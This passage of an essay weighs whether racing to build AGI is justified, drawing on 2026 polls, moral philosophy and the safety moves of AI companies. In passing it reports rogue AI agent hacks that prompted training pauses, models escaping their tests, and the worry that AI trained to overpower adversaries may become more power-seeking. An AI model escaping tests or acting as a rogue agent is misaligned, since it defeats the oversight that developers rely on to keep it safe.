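Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the survey question closest to this subject. The institute, a campaign group, surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025, after giving them short descriptions of the main terms. It reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who would accept safe superintelligence with people who reject it altogether. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

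Other polls measure support for particular policies. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that about 67% of 1,509 adults favoured pausing work on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed it. Respondents were told that some experts had proposed the pause, which may have increased support.

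In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill, including most Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Respondents judged the pause and the ban together, so the result does not show how many wanted both. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) compared several approaches in a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. It found that most preferred measures to make AI safe over either a ban or no rules.

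In a Fox News poll, about eight in ten registered voters chose developing AI carefully over developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But "careful" is an appealing word, and voters could have chosen it without believing that America would lose its lead as a result.

When pollsters don't force a choice, many Americans want both to slow AI down and to develop it faster than China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but also wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. Later that month, 64% of 2,140 adults told the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that AI was developing too quickly in the United States, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).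 In the same poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said that about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

These answers are consistent if China slows down too, or if the United States can stay ahead while being careful. They don't show that Americans would accept a pause that let China win, but they suggest that few have agreed to a race that sacrifices caution for speed. A government that wants to run such a race can't claim the public's consent merely because Americans want to beat China.

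Consent should also be informed. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% of 3,488 adults thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although the best American models have kept a small lead. Someone who wrongly believes her country is losing may agree to risks she would otherwise refuse. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Even such an election would secure the consent of only one country. All of these polls sampled Americans, who are about 4% of the people at risk.

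## Is a company justified because someone worse would build it?

AI companies can't claim that the public has agreed to a race, but many of their leaders say that staying out would not prevent one. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Dario Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which makes a similar argument. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic describes its work as a bet that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless.

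### Better us than them

A careful company might build AGI first, and do so more safely than a rival would have. Until then, it can study the strongest systems, and lawmakers and competitors may listen to it more than to a critic with no models of its own. OpenAI made a similar point in its 2018 charter, writing that safety advocacy would not be enough without work at the cutting edge.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the chance that AI causes a disaster depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks a company can therefore reduce the risk by making better choices and can lead other companies to do the same, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies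 then become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so his position overlaps with Aschenbrenner's.

OpenAI now also defends itself by arguing that competition keeps power from concentrating in one organisation. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say they want "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", in a post quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. On this view, a new company may do some good even if it is no more careful than the others. But each additional competitor makes it harder for the rest to slow down.

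A purely commercial company wants to be near the frontier because customers pay for good models. A company with Amodei's stated motives wants customers because they fund its research and give it influence. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) describes his hope that Anthropic's growing size would help him influence the industry's direction. Both motives usually lead a company to build a better model and sell it. This overlap makes Amodei's sincerity hard to judge, perhaps even for him, but it doesn't make him insincere.

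The motives conflict when safety costs money. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the record is mixed, because the company sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Since its stock market debut in November, Anthropic has also had public shareholders, who may be less patient with such sacrifices.

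### George's job

Philosophers were discussing this kind of reasoning long before AI companies existed. In a 1973 critique of utilitarianism, Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who is struggling to find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the research will continue without him. If he refuses, the job will probably go to someone who has no scruples and will pursue the research more zealously.

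Williams did not think George should take the job, though it seems obvious that he should if only results matter. He thought George's opposition to these weapons was part of what made him the person he was, and that George could not treat it as one more preference to weigh against everyone else's. Williams argued that a morality that requires George to set his opposition aside whenever someone else would behave worse is an attack on his integrity.

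This objection applies best to an engineer who thinks nobody should build superintelligence but joins an AI lab because her replacement would care less about safety. It applies less well to Amodei, who wants people to have powerful AI and hopes it will cure diseases, so he isn't betraying his convictions by building it, even if he is wrong about the risk.

George also differs from an AI company in ways that weaken the company's case. George would do some good by taking the job because he would work less zealously than the other candidate, but a company that wants to lead has to keep up with its rivals. He would also fill an existing post and so keep someone else out of it, whereas the founder of a company adds a competitor.

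Jonathan Glover examined a related excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, each stealing one person's lunch of a hundred beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover thought it absurd to excuse the bandits for this reason. He argued that if enough small contributions add up to a serious harm, each one counts as a fraction of that harm.

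An AI company therefore can't excuse itself by saying that it brings a dangerous technology forward by only a few weeks. It has to make the stronger claim that if it held back, a rival would speed up the technology by just as much. That is sometimes true, but Glover also wanted people to consider side effects, such as the influence of their example on others.

Even if someone worse would build AGI otherwise, a company that builds it may be complicit in the harm that AGI developers cause together. Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

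Defenders of a careful laboratory can reply that neither the bandits nor the gunmen do their victims any good. They might use Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery on a dying patient. The comparison is fair if the laboratory reduces the risk, although a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent.

### How replaceable is a leading laboratory?

In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei as saying that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, AGI might therefore arrive only slightly later. Many of its engineers would join other laboratories, and its customers would buy other models.

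But this doesn't show that AI would have advanced just as quickly if Anthropic had never existed. Amodei helped lead the development of GPT-3 at OpenAI, then left to co-found Anthropic, which became a serious competitor. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Each founder could point to other developers who might build AGI anyway, and each new company gave those developers another reason to hurry. The founders are still raising money for the race. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that when Amodei and Musk called for slower progress, xAI had raised $20 billion and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

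A vegetarian might open a slaughterhouse that treats animals more gently than its competitors do. Animals suffer less if it only takes business from those competitors, but more animals die if its good reputation persuades more people to eat meat. Similarly, a careful AI company does good when it replaces a careless one, but it may also attract people and money that would otherwise have stayed out of the field. Some excellent researchers might have refused to work on AGI anywhere else.

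The claim that "it would happen anyway" is even weaker for the companies as a group than for any one of them. Suppose there are five companies, and closing any one would delay AGI by only two months because the others would take over most of its work. Each could then say almost truthfully that it makes no difference. But closing all five might delay AGI by ten years. The individual delays add up to only ten months, so if each company counts only the effect of closing alone, more than nine years of the delay are left out.

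No company can close the other four, as a defender could point out, but a company can affect whether they slow down. If a leading laboratory shut down because it believed its work endangered everyone, politicians and the staff of other laboratories might take the danger much more seriously, or they might assume the business was failing. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, but someone who expects recruits' remarks about safety to change rival companies should not assume it is zero.

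A company making this argument also has to claim both that its presence changes little, to excuse its contribution to the race, and that its presence changes a lot, to justify joining. Both could be true if it affected how carefully others worked but not how fast. But a company that can set an industry's standards probably affects its speed too. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, neither is easy to replace, and a slowdown by both would matter a great deal.

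### What the companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it also lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The replaceability argument supports this change, since a company that stops alone leaves others to build the most advanced systems. The change also shows that a company known for caution was unwilling to promise to stop in a close race.

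In July, employees of leading laboratories published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). More than 1,100 people signed within days, including Amodei, and Anthropic endorsed the letter (the statement appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

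The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. The complaint is only partly fair, because a company that stops its own work cannot make its rivals stop theirs. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the laboratories want to be able to slow down. It is weaker evidence that their employers would do so, because a company gives up very little by asking for the tools.

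OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work that summer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents. In September, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

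Both companies remained leaders, but their pauses are weak evidence of whether they would have stopped without an accident. It is also unclear whether either paused because the other had. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Even if a rival kept training throughout that pause, it might still slow down later. In one stable outcome of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is behind races until it catches up with the leader, and only then slows down too.

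When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up the benefits of a public release. But a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it for research. Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow down but companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). If he is right, cancelled releases may protect customers without slowing the race much. They may also leave rivals less certain of what a company has already built.

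In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to slow the improvement of AI itself, not just withhold releases. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for safety research. He believes a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time.

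His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and international coordination. Anthropic committed only to the first step, in which evaluators were to have roughly the same access as employees. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this would let others check what Anthropic was doing but would not slow the company down. The plan also needs government help, because American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on limits.

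*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. This is the clearest example from 2026 of a rival following, but allowing inspection is a smaller concession than delay. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

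Infobae's criticism became less fair in November. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence than the summer's pauses that a leader can slow down by choice. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of that, perhaps because its rivals do not have to wait.

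Hours after Amodei announced these measures on 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass human abilities. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

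They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI wants the developers to agree on standards, whereas Amodei wants a law that lets regulators block training. So far, the companies have been more willing to match each other's proposals than to delay when a competitor does.

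### When would the argument succeed?

A careful company can justify joining a race if its presence makes catastrophe less likely overall. Suppose that without it, the first AGI would carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the company joins, it has a one-in-three chance of building AGI first, and its AGI would carry a 5% risk. The overall risk then falls to about 11.7%. But if its entry makes every developer hurry, adding four percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises to 15.7%, and the company should stay out.

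The result depends heavily on how much more careful the company is. If its own AGI would carry a 12% risk instead of 5%, joining lowers the overall risk by only one point, and even a small increase in speed could cancel the benefit. The company's influence on its rivals can matter just as much. If its own risk is 5% and it persuades them to reduce theirs from 15% to 12%, the overall risk falls to about 9.7%, assuming its entry doesn't make everyone hurry.

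These figures also leave out the danger from a careless rival that deploys its own AGI later. Amodei hopes that well-built AI will help defend people against AI that others build carelessly. Without such a defence, building AGI first would protect people much less.

It is hard to know how much more careful Anthropic is than its rivals. Anthropic says that about 6% of its research and development computing power recently went to safety work, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. That seems low for a company whose justification is its caution, though some safety research needs little computing power. The figure would be easier to judge if other companies published theirs, as Anthropic has encouraged them to. Anthropic is now moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, but its models escaped their tests, as OpenAI's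 did. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Amodei's September essay, said AI companies were "underinvesting in safety".

Benton planned to evaluate AI from outside the company. His choice casts doubt on the claim that careful people must build frontier systems to study them. If outside evaluators had full access, some of that research would not require another competitor. They don't yet have that access, so Anthropic's researchers can still learn things that outsiders can't.

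Influence counts in a company's favour only if the company uses it, and Anthropic does. Amodei proposes a law that would let regulators block his own company's training runs, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules. But influence over rules is worth little if the rules come too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes all day to say hello.

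The need for influence also doesn't show that a company has to lead. Amodei accepts that a race to the top works to some extent for a company that is behind, but says it works better for the leader. He also says that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". A company that wanted influence while speeding up the field as little as possible might choose to stay a few months behind. It would lose some customers and authority, but put less pressure on everyone else.

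If Anthropic's existence has brought AGI forward by a year, its six-week delay recovers less than an eighth of that time. AI is also shortening the time that remains by speeding up its own development. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without AI's help.

The hardest condition to meet is having a point at which the company would stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find this out. The replaceability argument also gives the company no reason to stop, because even if nobody could build AI safely, a careful company's version might still be less dangerous than a careless one's. Applied consistently, the argument would justify continuing at any level of danger, as long as someone worse was close behind.

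OpenAI's statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control conflicts with the argument in the same way. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to refuse even if a rival was about to go ahead. This is closer to Williams's view of George, that a person should not do some things even if someone else will do them with more enthusiasm.

A company could make such a promise credible by naming in advance the test results that would make it stop, and by letting outsiders publish the results. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal that predates these events, would extend the obligation to rivals. When a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause related work, and other developers would hear about the failure and pause too. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The weakest version relies on public pressure, which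 might not hold back a developer that expected to win. But a company that won't name any result that would make it stop is asking the public to trust its caution without saying when it would act on it.

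## If racing is imprudent, does the moral case fall too?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum spend nearly all of *Against racing to AGI* disputing the claim that racing serves a nation's interests. They target this claim because it is "less demanding" than the moral view, and they say their arguments "also undermine" that view. If they are right, anyone they persuade that racing is bad for America should also stop believing that America ought to race for the world's sake.

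"Less demanding" presumably means that the self-interest view is easier to establish. Its defenders need to show only that their own country would suffer if a rival won, whereas a moral defender has to show that the world would. But people can sometimes do a harder thing without being able to do an easier one, as someone who can swim the English Channel may never have learned to ride a bicycle. The moral case falls with the prudential case only if it depends on that case or if both depend on the same mistake.

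The moral case for racing could still hold if racing is imprudent, because an act can be right even when it harms the person who does it. A woman who risks her life by jumping into a river to save two children may be doing something admirable. States make sacrifices too. In the nineteenth century, Britain used its navy for decades to suppress the Atlantic slave trade, spending money and losing many sailors. Even if Britain lost more than it gained, it doesn't follow that it should have stopped.

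It is more plausible that the prudential and moral cases for racing share a mistake. Both rest on the same assumptions about AGI, decisive strategic advantage and rivals. They differ only in whether the result is supposed to matter for the nation's security or for the good of the world. An objection to any shared assumption therefore counts against both cases, but an objection about the nation's security might count only against the prudential one.

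### Which objections carry over?

The danger of a catastrophe that kills everyone is also a moral reason against racing, and usually a stronger one than the prudential reason. A government that cares only about Americans would count about 340 million deaths, while someone who cares about everyone equally would count more than 8 billion. For racing to look as good from this impartial view as it does to Americans, its benefits would have to reach everyone too.

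Even when the danger is too small to make racing imprudent, it can be large enough to make racing morally unjustified. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched states face a prisoner's dilemma when the loser gets nothing and the gap between losing and catastrophe is only as large as the gap between winning and losing. Each state then does better for itself by racing, whatever its rival does. But their combined payoff is 1.00 if both pause, 0.63 if one races and 0.55 if both race, so each state lowers the total by racing, even if its rival is already racing. This calculation assumes that it doesn't matter to the world which state wins, so anyone who defends racing on moral grounds has to show that it matters a great deal.

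Danger counts against racing only to the extent that racing increases it. If a rival is about to deploy AGI at the same risk anyway, as in Tan's model, a player who holds back protects neither itself nor anyone else. But leading matters less from an impartial point of view. Each of Tan's players wants to lead because the leader takes nearly everything. Someone who cares equally about both players has no reason to prefer either as leader, unless one would build AGI more safely or use it better.

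A real difference in safety would favour racing more strongly on moral grounds than on prudential ones. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 for each player, and one player's AGI is five percentage points less likely to cause one. By going first, that player reduces its own expected loss by 50 and the two players' combined expected loss by 100. This may be why the argument appeals to conscientious people, but it doesn't make their opinion of their own safety measures any more reliable.

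Doubts about whether winning would bring dominance also weaken the moral case, because a rival that cannot dominate other countries cannot impose a permanent tyranny on them. If victory is only half as likely to bring dominance as racers believe, racing prevents half as much harm, both to the racer and to the world. Here too the moral case suffers more than the prudential one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that progress in AI could give a country substantial advantages over its competitors even without dominance. It might win export markets or have better weapons, but much of that gain would be a loss to others. The hope of curing diseases sooner survives this objection because it does not depend on any country becoming dominant.

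Alternatives to racing count against both the prudential and the moral case for it, but the relevant alternatives may differ. An agreement gives a self-interested government a reason not to race only if it would serve the country better than racing, while a government that cares about everyone might prefer an agreement that is worse for its own country. Suppose China would accept inspections only if the United States gave up its lead in chips. An American president might reasonably think Americans would lose too much, even if the agreement would be much better for the world.

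Some agreements would have the opposite effect. The United States and China could agree to develop AI jointly and use it to dominate every other country. Both might prefer this to a race, which would make racing imprudent, but Brazilians, for example, might be no better off dominated by two countries than by one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that nations might enforce safety rules globally, perhaps with severe economic sanctions. Whether that would be good for the world depends partly on whether the countries bound by the rules helped write them.

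Deterrence can also serve the rivals better than it serves everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states might train AI systems to police and overpower their adversaries, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power. They are unsure how much danger this adds, because states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway. They also expect deterrence to end once developers no longer need large data centres that a rival can threaten. Two governments might still accept these risks to avoid being dominated by each other, but people in other countries would have less reason to.

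In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that reckless development could lock in certain values, even without a catastrophe. William MacAskill calls the result a "mistopia", a future that is permanently worse than it could have been. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer this as a reason to think racing is not in a nation's interest, but it is a much better objection to the moral case, because most of the people who would be worse off have not been born.

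Harms that fall only on the country that races weaken the moral case less than the prudential one. A rival might attack American data centres to stop the United States from reaching AGI, or a small group might use the technology to seize power in Washington. These risks give Americans strong reasons not to race. Viewed impartially, however, they are harms to only about 4% of humanity, and a defender of racing could argue that they are worth accepting to protect the other 96%.

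In practice, few of these costs would fall on the racer alone. A strike on a data centre could start a nuclear war, which would probably cause famine in countries that took no part in it. A coup in Washington would remove the reason for wanting a democracy to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim is therefore closer to the truth than the logic alone suggests. But some costs would still fall mainly on Americans, and those costs could defeat the prudential case.

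### A worked example

Racing could be justified on one ground but not the other, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that racing reduces the chance of rival dominance by 20 percentage points and raises the risk of extinction by 5 points. The harm of extinction is 1 for each person. The harm of rival dominance is *d* for each citizen of the racing country and averages *e* per person worldwide, both measured against whatever would happen if the rival did not dominate.

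For each citizen, racing prevents an expected loss of 0.2*d* and adds one of 0.05, so it is prudent if *d* is greater than 0.25. Likewise, it is better for the world if *e* is greater than 0.25. If *d* and *e* are equal, the prudential and moral cases either both succeed or both fail, but *d* and *e* can differ. China might treat a defeated United States harshly because it had been a rival, while changing little in Kenya. If the alternative to Chinese dominance is American dominance, a Kenyan might also see less difference between the two than an American would.

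Suppose *d* is 0.4 and *e* is 0.1. Racing is then prudent but makes the world worse off. Now suppose both are 0.4, because Chinese dominance would be equally bad for everyone, but racing also risks provoking a preventive attack. That risk adds an expected loss of 0.04 for each American and none for anyone else. Racing is then imprudent but makes the world better off.

| | Expected loss prevented | Expected loss added | Is racing better? |
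|---|---|---|---|
| **Dominance is worse for the racer** (*d* = 0.4, *e* = 0.1) | | | |
| Each citizen of the racing country | 0.08 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Average person worldwide | 0.02 | 0.05 | No |
| **Dominance is equally bad for all, but the racer may be attacked** (*d* = *e* = 0.4) | | | |
| Each citizen of the racing country | 0.08 | 0.09 | No |
| Average person worldwide | 0.08 | 0.052 | Yes |

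The worldwide loss in the last row is only slightly above 0.05, because Americans are about 4% of humanity and 4% of 0.04 is 0.0016. Racing would still be better for the world as long as the expected loss from the attack were below 0.75 per American, equivalent to a 75% chance that the attack killed every American.

Hardly anyone would say that the United States was obliged to accept such a risk. An act can be best for the world without being a duty, since morality may not demand that much of the person acting. The example therefore shows only that an imprudent race could be better for the world. Such a race might still wrong the people it endangered without their consent, including Americans.

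Governments are also unlikely to act on the moral case alone. According to Roussel and colleagues, critics of a moratorium assume that a policy is feasible only if it serves a state's interests. If that assumption is roughly true, a government convinced that racing was bad for its own country would probably stop, whatever it thought about the rest of the world. This is a good practical reason to attack the prudential case first, even though defeating it does not settle the moral one.

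### Adding future people

So far the example has counted only people now alive. If births continued at the 2025 rate for another 1,000 years, about 16 people would be born for each person alive today. If we count them equally and treat each life that extinction would prevent as a loss of 1, extinction would mean a loss of about 17 for each person now alive. Adding 5 percentage points to the risk of extinction would therefore mean an expected loss of about 0.85 instead of 0.05.

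The expected loss that racing prevents depends on how long the rival's dominance would last. If *e* stays at 0.4 for everyone who would live under it, racing would prevent a loss of only about 0.14 over 50 years of dominance, far less than the 0.85 that racing added. Over the full 1,000 years, it would prevent about 1.35. The loss prevented equals the loss added if dominance lasts about 600 years.

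Nobody knows how long the dictatorship would last. Suppose it would last either 50 years or the full 1,000. Racing would then be better for the world only if the chance of its lasting 1,000 years were at least 58%. A defender of racing who appeals to future generations therefore needs good evidence that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, and the horrors of shorter dictatorships are not evidence of that.

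The length of humanity's future also matters. A regime with a 0.1% chance of falling each year would rule for an average of about 630 of the next 1,000 years, just long enough to make racing better. But if humanity would otherwise survive for 10,000 years, the same regime would rule for only about a tenth of that time. Racing would then prevent an expected loss of about 1.35 but add an expected loss of about 8. The longer the future might be, the closer to permanent a dictatorship has to be before preventing it is worth a given risk of extinction.

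The calculation could also change if a world government prevented later wars, making extinction less likely, or if it recklessly built more dangerous AI because nobody could stop it. Someone who thinks that failing to create a happy person harms nobody would give extinction much less weight, but should still care about the people who would actually live under a dictatorship. On that view, counting future generations can strengthen the case for racing.

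None of this changes the prudential result unless the nation also counts its future citizens. If dominance would be temporary, racing in the example is both imprudent and worse for the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion about morality would then be correct, but the possible attack on America would have almost nothing to do with why.

### When the national interest is a moral reason

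Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a cosmopolitan morality in mind when they describe the moral view. But many people who say their government ought to race mean that it owes this to its own citizens. For them the national interest is itself a moral reason, so if racing harms the nation, their moral case fails directly.

The American diplomat George Kennan, who helped design the policy of containing the Soviet Union, held a view of this kind. In *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985), he writes that a government is "an agent, not a principal", and that its main obligation is to the interests of the society it represents. He compares it to a lawyer with a client or a doctor with a patient. These interests are military security, the integrity of political life and the people's well-being. He considers these needs neither good nor bad in themselves, but says that a government takes on the duty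 to meet them when it accepts the responsibility of governing.

Morgenthau (1978), in *Politics Among Nations*, a founding text of the realist school of international relations, argues that a person may sacrifice himself to defend a principle such as liberty, but a state has no right to make that sacrifice on behalf of the people in its care. He calls national survival a moral principle, and he calls prudence, the weighing of political consequences, the supreme virtue in politics.

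If Morgenthau is right, imprudence makes racing wrong, at least for a government. On his view, a president who endangered Americans to save other countries from tyranny would be breaking a duty. An act doesn't generally have to benefit the actor to be right, but something like that requirement could apply to governments.

Kennan's comparison with a lawyer suggests an exception, because a client can tell her lawyer to settle a dispute generously. Citizens could likewise choose to bear a risk for other countries' sake. British voters and campaigners, for example, pressed their government to act against the slave trade. But American leaders have told voters that racing will make them safer, not that it is a sacrifice. If that is false, voters who support the race have not agreed to the risk it involves.

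Neither writer offers much support for a race to dominate the world. Kennan says that a government escapes moral reproach only if its idea of national security is reasonable, which includes accepting that other countries' security needs are as legitimate as its own. He adds that security in a nuclear age can only be relative and depends partly on what rivals intend. A decisive strategic advantage would make one country almost completely secure by leaving every other country at its mercy. On Kennan's view, a government might race to avoid being dominated, but it could not treat its own dominance as an entitlement.

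He also denies that the United States has a duty to make the rest of the world democratic. He thinks interfering in another country's internal affairs is defensible only when that country's practices seriously injure American interests, not just American sensibilities. He accepts that promoting democracy sometimes serves those interests, but wants evidence in each case. Someone who agrees with him must therefore give up much of the argument that America should race to spread freedom, and is left with the argument from national interest, which fails if racing is imprudent.

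Morgenthau distrusts any nation that identifies its own aims with the moral law, a temptation he says all nations feel and few resist for long. He thinks it is easier to be fair to other nations if we see every nation, including our own, as pursuing its interests. An American who accepted this view would be wary of titles such as "The Free World Must Prevail", and equally wary of Chinese claims to be resisting hegemony on behalf of humanity.

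A defender of racing might quote Morgenthau on Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. Chamberlain wanted peace, but in Morgenthau's judgement his policy helped to make the Second World War inevitable. Churchill's motives were narrower and more concerned with personal and national power, yet his policies turned out better both morally and politically. This is a fair warning to people who favour restraint because it sounds peaceful. But Morgenthau's point is that good motives do not guarantee good results, and that also applies to people who would race to defend freedom.

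Most people hold the more moderate view that a government should give its citizens extra weight without ignoring everyone else. In the worked example where dominance is worse for the racer, each American gains 0.03 from racing and each foreigner loses about 0.03. Since there are about 24 foreigners for every American, the government would have to count each American as much as about 26 foreigners for racing to be the better choice. In the example where the racer may be attacked, each American loses 0.01 from racing and each foreigner gains 0.03, so the government would have to count each American as much as 72 foreigners for holding back to be the better choice.

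Some governments may behave as if they used weights of that size, since most rich countries spend less than 1% of their national income on foreign aid. But spending money on one's own people is easier to justify than endangering others for their sake. A father may buy his daughter a bicycle instead of giving the money to a hungry stranger, but he may not run the stranger over to get his daughter to school on time. So the extra weight given to citizens should probably be much smaller when a special duty to them is used to justify exposing foreigners to a risk of death.

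### When every government protects its own

Special duties can also be self-defeating when everyone has them. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, Parfit (1979) pointed out that a moral theory can give different people different aims. Under common-sense morality, for example, each parent should look after his or her own children. If all parents succeed, their children can end up worse off than if none had.

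Suppose you and a stranger each have a child. Each of you can give either your own child a benefit worth 10 or the other's child one worth 15. Whatever the stranger does, your child gets 10 more if you benefit her. But if you both put your own child first, each child gets 10 instead of the 15 they would get if you both helped the other's child. Neither of you is being selfish, and you are both doing what you think a good parent should do. Parfit developed this argument in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, where he called a moral theory that leads to this result directly collectively self-defeating.

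If the American and Chinese governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, they are in the same position as the parents. Each races because it owes more to its own people than to the other's. Racing best protects its own people given what the other does, but when both race out of duty, both peoples are in more danger than if both governments had held back, just as they would be if the governments had raced out of selfishness.

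The self-interest theory is collectively self-defeating too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when a market exceeds a certain critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. But a defender of the theory can reply that each firm did the best it could given what the others did, and that the theory is meant to identify only what is best for each person, not for the group.

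Parfit thought that a defender of common-sense morality could not give this answer so easily, because morality is by nature shared. Its standards apply to all of us, so it is a serious fault if we would all fail by those standards when we all followed them. He concluded that common-sense morality needs revising for such cases. Roughly, when enough other people will do the same, each of us should do what would make everyone's children better off, even if that means not putting our own first.

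Applied to governments, the revision turns a duty to protect citizens into a reason for joint restraint. It doesn't require a government to hold back alone, since that would leave its citizens less protected than any other country's. But a government that could get a reliable agreement and still preferred to race could not justify this by its duty to its citizens, because the agreement would protect them better than a race between the two countries. So if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, this moral case for racing weakens as verification improves, even though racing remains prudent for each government unless penalties or rewards change the payoffs.

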